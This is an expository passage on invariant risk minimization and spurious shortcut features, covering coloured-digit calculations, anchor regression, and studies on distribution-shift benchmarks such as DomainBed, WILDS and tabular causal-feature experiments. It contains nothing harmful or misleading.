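The standard example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The digit's shape therefore predicts the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

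A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Suppose the label, shape and colour each take the value +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. On the pooled training data, the best colour rule predicts +0.7 or −0.7, and the best shape rule predicts +0.5 or −0.5.

| Rule | Loss at 90% agreement | Loss at 80% agreement | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 and +0.07 |
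| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 |

The colour rule has a lower total loss than the shape rule (0.51 against 0.75), so ordinary training selects it. But its predictions are underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, which makes its gradients nonzero. Their squares add up to 0.0098, so λ has to exceed about 24 before the shape rule has the lower penalized loss.

The trained networks behaved roughly as intended:

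| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

### What the colour was worth

A rule that follows the colour is right as often as the colour agrees with the label. It therefore beats the invariant rule whenever agreement exceeds 75%, as it does in both training environments.

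Now suppose the model will meet a mix of contexts, a share q with 90% agreement and the rest with 10%. The accuracy of the colour rule is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

which exceeds 0.75 when q is above 81.25%. Dropping the colour pays only if the misleading contexts make up more than 18.75% of use.

The same reasoning works for any shortcut. If removing it lowers accuracy by L points where the shortcut holds and raises accuracy by G points where it misleads, removal improves overall accuracy when the share of misleading cases exceeds L/(L + G). For the trained networks, L is 16.6 and G is 49.8, so the threshold is 25%. A developer can therefore check premise 2, that the misleading contexts are common enough to matter, by estimating their share and comparing it with the threshold.

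A predictor that has the context as an input does better than either rule. It follows the colour where agreement is 90% and reverses it where agreement is 10%, so it is right 90% of the time in both contexts.

| Share of contexts with 90% agreement | Colour rule | Invariant rule | Rule that knows the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
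| 0% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

Eastwood and colleagues (2023) make this comparison over the full range of colour agreement in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* and conclude that the invariant predictor discards information that could have been useful. The section "Using a feature only where it holds" covers ways to recognise the context.

Accuracy understates the loss. When colour agrees with the label in 90% of images, shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of images, and that label is right 96% of the time. In the other 30%, colour is right 75% of the time. A predictor that used both features could assign 96% confidence to its answers in the first group and 75% in the second, whereas the invariant predictor assigns 75% to every answer. An evenly split label carries one bit of information, of which the two features together supply 0.60 bits and shape alone supplies 0.19.

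All of this depends on the shape being a fairly weak predictor. If the shape were right 95% of the time, a colour with 90% agreement would never outweigh it, and dropping the colour would change no decisions. If the shape were always right, dropping the colour would lose no information either. Premise 3 is therefore a matter of degree. Removing the shortcut loses little when the core features nearly determine the answer, and more when they leave it in doubt.

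The toxicity classifier shows the same pattern. The word "gay" multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 13 in the Wikipedia data, so it can change a decision only if the rest of the comment puts those odds between about 1:13 and 1:1. The classifier would flag an openly hostile comment without the word, but the word might change the decision on a short or ambiguous one.

An invariant predictor can also use some features whose correlation with the label is unstable. In Eisenstein's miniature language, the link between "delicious" and praise would vary between websites where people use negation more or less often, but an ideal invariant predictor could read the word together with "is" or "isn't" and lose nothing. An invariant image classifier has to give up the colour because nothing in a single image shows whether the colour is reliable. Invariant training can therefore keep a feature whose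 meaning depends on the rest of the text, but not one whose meaning depends on the setting.

This only works if the model can compute the combination. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a target equal to X², where X varies symmetrically around zero and its spread differs between environments. The only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, even though X determines the target. A model too simple to combine "isn't" with "delicious" might have to drop both words for the same reason.

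### How many environments it takes

The coloured digits are an easy case, with one unstable feature and two environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a data model with some stable features and d unstable ones. If the features mix linearly, the best solution to the IRM problem is the invariant predictor only when there are more than d environments; with d or fewer, it uses unstable features.

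Changes in the strengths of unstable features can cancel each other out. Suppose slang and capital letters both indicate toxicity and are equally noisy. Slang has a strength of 1 on one website and 3 on another, while capital letters have strengths of 3 and 1. Their sum has a strength of 4 on both websites, so it passes the check as if it were stable. A third website, where the strengths were 2 and 5, would show that it isn't, because the sum there would be 7. Language models' representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so if many of them were unstable, a developer would need many environments.

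With non-linear models, more environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinary predictor on data far from it. The penalty is nearly the same for both. If the unstable correlations reverse at test time, the constructed predictor is wrong almost every time. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered every situation the model might meet, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

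What invariant prediction gives up also depends on the source of the correlation. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) made several versions of the coloured digits. In one, the way images are selected links colour to label, but the probability of the label given the whole image is the same in every environment. The best ordinary predictor is then already invariant, so nothing has to be given up. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this is common when people label the data, since they judge the same input in much the same way wherever it comes from. Toxicity labels may partly fit this pattern, although annotators from different communities can disagree, as they do about reclaimed slurs.

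### The gap between the penalty and the ideal

The gradient penalty checks less than the original condition does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could solve the problem exactly. They made the shape right 90% of the time and let the colour agree with the label in 80% and 75% of training cases. These are the losses (always predicting zero gives 0.5):

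| Colour agreement | Ordinary training | Ideal invariant predictor | Predictor chosen under a strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last column has a penalty of exactly zero, yet it relies on colour more than an ordinarily trained predictor does. It outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate a positive label, and 0.29 when only shape does. Among cases with an output of 0.96, the average label is 0.93 in the training environment with 75% agreement, but 0 in the test. The outputs of 0.29 are far too low in the test, which cancels the error in the outputs of 0.96, so no overall rescaling would help. The penalty is zero because it only detects whether such a rescaling would help.

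More training environments don't solve this if the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. Raising λ makes it worse by increasing reliance on the colour. The example is less alarming than the losses suggest, because all three predictors give the label that matches the shape and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) identifies a related weakness, that the penalty can be small in every training environment and still large in the test.

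Random variation between samples can also leave no useful predictor that is perfectly invariant. If the shape is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of cases in three samples, instead of exactly 25% in each, a strict version of the penalty allows only the predictor that always outputs zero. Developers therefore have to choose a λ that tolerates some variation, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for their IRM networks partly by test accuracy, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do. On the original coloured digits, choosing by training data alone would have given a predictor with a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

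### Tests on text

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, extended tests of IRM from toy data to real sentence pairs, using the same inference task as the overlap and negation experiments. On the toy data, IRM got every test case right and ordinary training got every one wrong, but their results on real text were much closer.

They fine-tuned BERT on about 305,000 pairs from SNLI and 245,000 from MNLI. To create environments, they first trained a separate model on only the shortcut, which was the hypothesis without its premise for SNLI and a set of overlap measures for MNLI. They then sampled pairs so that the shortcut gave the right answer in 70% of the biased cases in one environment and 90% in the other. They therefore had to know the shortcut beforehand, although one of the method's main attractions is not needing to.

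| Test pairs | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, IRM | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Shortcut gives no clear answer | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Shortcut misleads | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

(The SNLI figures are accuracies, and the MNLI figures are F1 scores that give both labels equal weight.)

On SNLI, IRM lost 6.0 points on pairs where the shortcut held and gained 2.5 on pairs where it misled. By the formula above, the misleading pairs would have to make up more than about 71% of the two groups combined for IRM to produce a net gain. The 2.5-point gain is uncertain because scores on the misleading pairs varied by about 2 points between runs. Human annotators also disagreed more often about those pairs, so we can't expect any method to do as well on them as on the others.

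Oddly, IRM improved on entailed pairs with little overlap but got slightly worse on high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, where overlap is best known to mislead. It also scored lower on HANS than ordinary training did. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM needed plenty of data and a shortcut that was common and strong. With less data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

A newer test is more favourable to IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared IRM with ordinary training on judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic and telling thrillers from romances. For each task they created a shortcut in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that depended on a hidden cause of the label, and selecting examples. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, IRM beat ordinary training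 in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training in all nine.

The break-even share of reversed cases in any one combination could range from 4% to 63%, depending on how the gains and losses pair up. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, which probably made the problem easier than fine-tuning a whole network. They also report that shortcuts with a meaning of their own, such as actors' names, require careful tuning of the penalty.

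### When a cause is missing from the input

Invariant prediction is often justified by causation. If the features cause the label, their relation to it should survive changes elsewhere. But a model may not see all the causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example with a target Y, a visible cause C₂, a hidden cause C₁ and a feature X that does not affect Y:

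Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor that uses only the visible cause has a mean squared error of 2. Adding the non-causal feature X lowers the error to 1.5, because X carries some information about C₁ that the visible cause does not.

Whether X is safe to use depends on what changes. If extra noise with variance v affects X, the error of a predictor fitted beforehand rises to 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than leaving X out once v exceeds 2. But if the average of C₁ moves by δ, the error is 2 + δ² without X and 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so X makes the predictor more robust even though it is non-causal. The relation between Y and C₂ alone is not invariant, because the average of Y for a given C₂ changes with the average of C₁.

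Whether a slur is an attack can depend on who wrote the comment and what came before it, but a moderation classifier often sees only the comment. Words that hint at the missing information are then more useful for prediction than their causal role suggests.

### Anchor regression

Full use and full invariance are not the only options. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a form of linear regression with a dial between them. It requires an "anchor" A, a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a record of which source each example came from. The method chooses coefficients b to minimise

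E[ ((Id − P_A)(Y − Xb))² ] + γ · E[ (P_A(Y − Xb))² ]

where E is the average over the training data, Y − Xb is the prediction error, P_A picks out the part of the error that A can predict linearly, and (Id − P_A) leaves the rest. If A simply names the environment, the second term measures how far the average error in each environment is from zero. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. As γ grows, the method insists more and more on errors that are unrelated to the environment.

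In one of their examples, A is +1 or −1 and H is a hidden variable:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal coefficient is 1. But a high X also suggests a high H, so ordinary regression gives 1.67. With the noise terms and H all having variance 1, the anchor solution works out as b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from 1.67 at γ = 1 towards 1 as γ grows. Now let a new environment replace A with a fixed shift t. The mean squared errors are:

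| Shift t | Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but it has the lowest error of the three only in the last row. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the worst error over all shifts up to a size set by γ. In this example the limit is √γ, so γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to about 2.24. A developer can therefore choose how large a shift to protect against, and give up only as much accuracy as that protection requires. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider exact invariance too conservative for most purposes, because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large.

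Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor produces in training. In another of the paper's examples, the shift affects the hidden variable, and the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. The theorem is also limited to linear models. The λ in IRMv1 looks similar to γ, but it has no such guarantee, and in the example from Kamath and colleagues it moved the predictor in the wrong direction.

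### The case for the guarantee

Defenders of invariance can accept all of these drawbacks because they aim for the best worst-case performance, not the best average. Arjovsky and colleagues set out to minimise the highest loss over all possible environments, including unobserved ones. By that standard, no rule beats the invariant rule for the coloured digits. In an even mix of contexts with 90% and 10% agreement, the colour carries no information, so no rule that is blind to the context can average more than 75% accuracy. Such a rule therefore cannot exceed 75% in both contexts, and the invariant rule reaches 75% in each.

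This matters most when someone else chooses the context. Someone trying to get abuse past a moderation system can look for the cases where its shortcuts fail, and past frequencies are a poor guide to what that person will try next. The argument is also stronger when errors in the misleading context do more harm than errors elsewhere. If they did five times as much harm, perhaps because they silenced gay users on their own forum, the colour rule would need the favourable context to make up about 96% of use, instead of 81.25%.

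*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) extends the defence to large language models. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, argues that training a model to predict likely text rewards it for repeating common falsehoods. He judges a statement's truth by whether it holds up as the environment changes, not by how probable it is in one body of text. A model of the true process may even have a higher training error than one that exploits spurious correlations, so lower accuracy on familiar data is not in itself an objection to invariant prediction.

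He accepts that there may be a trade-off between how many situations a description covers (breadth) and how much it reveals about any one of them (depth). Most cyclists cannot draw a bicycle accurately, but they can predict how one will behave at different speeds and in different weather. This is a good reason to prefer breadth in a general theory. It is less persuasive for a classifier that will be used on only one website, where most of the useful information is in the local details.

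The guarantee also holds only if the training method finds the invariant predictor and the core relation stays fixed. The trained IRM network reached 66.9% on the test, below the invariant predictor's 75%. If annotators in a new environment mislabelled 40% of the digits instead of 25%, the accuracy of the shape rule would drop to 60%, regardless of colour.

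## Whether distribution-shift benchmarks favour dropping unstable features

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the shortcut or deliberately reversed it, so they decided how often it would mislead the model. Distribution-shift benchmarks mostly use data from different hospitals, websites or groups of people, where correlations vary naturally. That makes them a more realistic test of premise 2, that misleading contexts occur often enough in use to matter.

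Methods that try to discard unstable features have rarely done better than ordinary training on these benchmarks. Shortcuts may seldom do much harm in practice, or the benchmarks may contain few shifts that would expose the harm.

### How the benchmarks work

A distribution-shift benchmark is a set of labelled data divided by source. The sources, usually called domains, are environments in the sense used above. Researchers train a model on some of the domains, then measure its accuracy on new examples from those domains (in-domain accuracy) and on examples from domains left out of training (out-of-domain accuracy).

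*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, to compare methods fairly. Earlier papers had used different data, networks and rules for choosing settings. One of the datasets, PACS, contains images of seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model might train on the first three styles and be tested on the sketches.

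*WILDS* (2020) collects distribution shifts from real applications, and two of its tasks use text. In one of them, CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the dataset records which of eight demographic groups each comment mentions. The model's score is its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the 16 combinations of a group and a label. A classifier that is right about most comments but flags harmless ones about gay people as toxic would score badly.

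The other text task is to predict an Amazon customer's star rating of a product from the text of their review. In the version that *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes, models train on reviews by 5,008 customers and are tested on reviews by 1,334 others, with an average of 75 reviews per customer. The score is the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, so a model has to work for nearly all customers to score well. A word like "fine" could be an unstable feature if some customers use it for three-star products and others for four-star ones.

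### Ordinary training was hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the best published results across DomainBed. On digits rotated by 15 degrees, it scored 98.9%, while a specialised method called DIVA scored 98.7%. The 2021 version of their paper covered fourteen algorithms, and none of them, including Lopez-Paz's own method, IRM, beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

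Scores on DomainBed have risen a great deal since then, but it's not clear that the specialised methods caused the rise. Newer methods start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web images, and *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) asks whether stronger pretraining alone explains the improvement. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual pretraining on labelled images, because that pretraining can give a model information about the test domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM++, a 2025 version of ordinary training with more tuning, again beat all the recent methods.

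The pattern also appears in at least one recent test of language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The classifiers did worse on datasets left out of training, by 8.4 points for the Llama version. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on those datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Projecting out a subspace, a method related to the projection described in the first section, gave the worst result. According to the paper, the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify a malicious prompt, so removing the former damages the latter.

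Zhu and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary training does so well on the image benchmarks. A single classifier can be right in every domain, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and a cartoon, so pooling the domains does no harm. In language, the right answer for the same input may depend on the domain, as when two groups of annotators disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Zhu and colleagues prove that pooled training is suboptimal in such cases, but their remedy is to give the model information about the domain rather than remove a feature.

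Results also depend on the kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test contains kinds of input absent from training (such as sketches for a model trained on photographs), from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes. Most of the datasets mainly have diversity shift, so they reveal little about what happens when a shortcut stops working. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that removal methods are better suited to datasets with a simple shortcut that shifts strongly, such as the coloured digits, than to the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed. Even on coloured digits, IRM beat ordinary training in that paper by only 3 points with 500 training examples and 1 point with 2,000.

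### Causal features in sixteen tables

All these comparisons depend on how well a training method finds the stable features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, where each row is a person or case and each column is a named property such as age or education. The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and the domains differed in attributes such as race.

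For each task, they consulted the research literature and sorted the columns by their relation to the outcome. In the task of predicting whether someone has diabetes, the columns include:

| Group | Relation to diabetes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences it | Education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | May influence it, and diabetes may influence the feature in return | Obesity, diet |
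| Anti-causal | Results from it | High blood pressure, heart disease |

They then trained a range of models on the causal columns alone, on the causal and arguably causal columns, and on all columns. If causal relations are the stable ones, models that use only causal columns should lose less accuracy in a new domain, and perhaps be more accurate than the others there.

In all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models with all the columns had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than models with only the causal columns. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains, even though anti-causal columns record effects of the outcome, such as results of diabetes, rather than its causes. Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM and similar methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and these methods did no better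 than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal columns.

The comparison was sometimes lopsided. In two tasks with intensive care data, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 columns as causal, and so few columns were unlikely to match the full set. But their broader selection, which had 1,445 columns in those tasks, also did worse than the full set.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, used the same three selections to look for the cause. These are their results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

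| Columns | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Most of the gain came from the arguably causal columns, which may well be real causes. The remaining columns, which were clearly non-causal, added only 0.3 points out of domain, and with a simple neural network they lowered accuracy by about half a point. In these results, then, the loss from dropping features came mainly from those whose causal role was uncertain.

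Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra columns to hidden causes whose distribution changes between domains. The non-causal feature in Zuo and Wang's example helped for the same reason.

Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular datasets rarely meet the conditions behind the theoretical guarantee for causal prediction, though they don't claim to have refuted the theory. The guarantee requires that the data include every direct cause, that the causes affect the outcome in the same way in every domain, and that the other variables may change by any amount. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only when the shift was strong. They conclude that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

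### What tables can show about language models

Deleting a column leaves every other column untouched, so premise 4, that the edit removes nothing else, holds by construction. Accuracy still fell in new domains. If removing a feature makes a language model worse, the cause may therefore be the loss of a useful feature rather than a fault in the removal tool.

In other respects, tabular data is a poor guide to text. A health survey records only a few of the causes of diabetes, whereas a film review usually contains everything a reader needs to judge whether it is positive. Premise 3, that the remaining features suffice, is therefore more plausible for many language tasks than for medical prediction. Content moderation is more like the tabular case because the context is often missing.

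A language model's features also lack column names, so experts can't go through its activations and mark the causal ones, as they could with a variable like smoking in diabetes data. Correlations in social and medical data may also be unusually stable. High blood pressure accompanies diabetes in every population, while the word "gay" can be a sign of abuse on one website and an ordinary word on another.

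### Benchmarks without a reversal

When researchers plot many models by in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, the points often fall close to a rising line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports this pattern for several image tasks, including satellite and wildlife photographs. If models improved by exploiting shortcuts that fail elsewhere, some models with higher in-domain accuracy should do worse in new domains. Many researchers took this pattern to mean that such shortcuts are rare.

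*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) rejects this inference. It calls a benchmark misspecified if its test domains contain no shift that makes the shortcut harmful. Ordinary training does well on such a benchmark because the model can still use the shortcut in the test domains.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If a second hospital also took most of its X-rays after treatment, the model would score well there too, and a benchmark made from the two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

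*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, written a year earlier by three of the same researchers, states that a benchmark is useful only if the link between the shortcut and the label is reversed in the test domain, or is much weaker relative to the noise.

A small calculation shows what "much weaker" might mean. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a core feature equals the label plus random noise with variance 1. The shortcut equals k times the label plus independent noise of the same size, with k = 1 in the training domain. A model adds the core feature to w times the shortcut and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

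Φ( (1 + kw) / √(1 + w²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The accuracies for three models are:

| Weight on the shortcut (w) | k = 1 (as in training) | k = 0.7 | k = 0 | k = −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 76% | 50% |

The model with w = 1 does best in training. If the test domain has k = 0.7, both models that use the shortcut still beat the one that ignores it, so a benchmark built from these two domains would reward the shortcut. At k = 0 or k = −1, the models with better in-domain accuracy have worse out-of-domain accuracy. The model with w = 1 falls behind the one that ignores the shortcut once k drops below about 0.41, so the shortcut has to lose more than half its strength, but doesn't have to reverse, before the benchmark can detect any harm.

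Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that when their conditions hold, there is no "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. A benchmark that shows this pattern strongly therefore does not meet their conditions. They audited the leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found the pattern in most of them, listing only a few that pass. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

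DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, like the original, includes a domain where the usual link between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the standard methods did well in the two domains where the colour usually matches the label and poorly in the reversed one. Adding a training domain with 70% agreement between colour and label didn't solve this, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. These methods apparently needed a reversal in the training data to perform well on one in the test.

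The argument about misspecified benchmarks also has a limit. A benchmark chosen because the shortcut fails in it can show which methods still work when it fails, but not how often such failures occur in use, which is the subject of premise 2. If most naturally collected datasets lack a harmful shift, that may be evidence that such shifts are uncommon, but only weak evidence, because researchers chose those datasets for convenience and the averages may hide a great deal.

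### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to look for failures that average accuracy hides. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used optimisation to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. They counted a subset if the correlation (r) between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the subset was below −0.3.

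| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormality | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumours | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumours | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
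| PACS | Objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation (r) was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000 images. The positive correlation must therefore come from the other 16,433 images, where the gains were large enough to outweigh the losses on more than three quarters of the test set.

A search like this could produce negative correlations by chance, or by collecting mislabelled and unusually hard examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked for both. They measured the correlations on models not used in the search, and the effect persisted, though its strength differed when those models came from a different family of architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

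It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients are in the category "Pleural Other" (certain conditions of the lining of the lungs), against 61% in the whole test set, and the mix of sexes and races also differs. AI-generated descriptions for the image datasets were unreliable. A shortcut is also not the only possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to eliminate the rising line.

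The text result comes from small, old language models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the image tasks, the correlations in the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set of images, or may have seen both on the web, so neither set is clearly in-domain or out-of-domain for them. The same problem affects any large language model tested on public data.

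They also argue that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds in aggregate. The link between gender and occupation is so widespread that it will appear in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on it will look accurate on both and still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

OODSelect does not identify the responsible feature or test the effect of removing it. A better model may do worse on half of the toxic-comment test and better on the other half because it relies on the same word in both. Deleting that word would then improve results on the first half and worsen them on the second.

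### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that which method looks best for fixing a shortcut depends heavily on the benchmark. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds, where the background of a picture usually matches the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

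They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To compare problems, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

K = log [ p(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / p(worst-group labels | ordinary model) ]

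The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. A high K means discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. If K is near or below zero, the worst group is hard for some other reason.

Of the two text benchmarks, CivilComments had a K of 1.00 and agreed fairly well with similar benchmarks, while MultiNLI had a K of −0.15 and failed the third requirement. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair data used in the experiments on negation, and its supposed shortcut is the presence of negation words. A model discouraged from using them did no better on the worst group, as one would expect if the right answers there often depend on "not".

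Even on CivilComments, the best of the 22 methods reached only 72.5% in the worst group. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure K on their own data and pick a method that works on the benchmark whose K is closest. They consider it a mistake to average over benchmarks, because they may measure different things.

### How often and how strongly a link reverses

These findings are compatible. Nastl and Hardt show that extra features help across the moderate shifts found in ordinary tabular data, and the two papers led by Salaudeen show that the usual averages can miss shifts, or parts of a test set, where such features do harm. Whether a shortcut helps overall depends on how common the harmful cases are and how much the feature's link to the label changes in them.

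The threshold L/(L + G) from the coloured digits depends on both quantities. In the calculation above, suppose most contexts have k = 0.7, where using the shortcut with w = 1 gains 4.4 points over ignoring it. If the link reverses completely in the remaining contexts, using the shortcut lowers the score there by 34.1 points, and removing it is better overall once those contexts exceed about 11% of use. If the link disappears instead, the loss is 8.1 points, and removal is better only once those contexts exceed about 35%.

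A single average can't distinguish these situations. If the link reverses in 10% of comments on one website and disappears in 31% on another, the model with w = 1 has an average accuracy of 84.7% on both, slightly better than the 84.1% it would get without the shortcut. But its accuracy on the affected comments is 50% on the first site, no better than chance, and 76% on the second. As "How to specify and measure collateral loss" explains, a developer would need the accuracy for each context to see that the problem is far more serious for the people who write the affected comments on the first site.

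## Why removing a redundant feature can still lower accuracy

Premise 3, that the remaining features suffice for the right answer, failed for the coloured digits because the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove that removing a shortcut can increase a model's error even when the remaining features determine the answer completely. This can happen because a shortcut that is available during training affects what the model learns about other features.

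### Three reasons for a drop in accuracy

Khani and Liang separate this effect from two that were already known. In a post about the paper, the Stanford AI Lab pairs each reason with a remedy:

| Reason for the drop | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The core features are noisy or incomplete | In a blurred photograph, the background helps to identify the object | Collect better features, such as sharper images |
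| Removal damages the core features | Removing signs of gender from a picture of a weightlifter also removes the weights | Remove the shortcut more precisely |
| Removal changes which solution training finds | The training examples are too few or too similar to settle every weight | Collect more varied examples, or use unlabelled ones |

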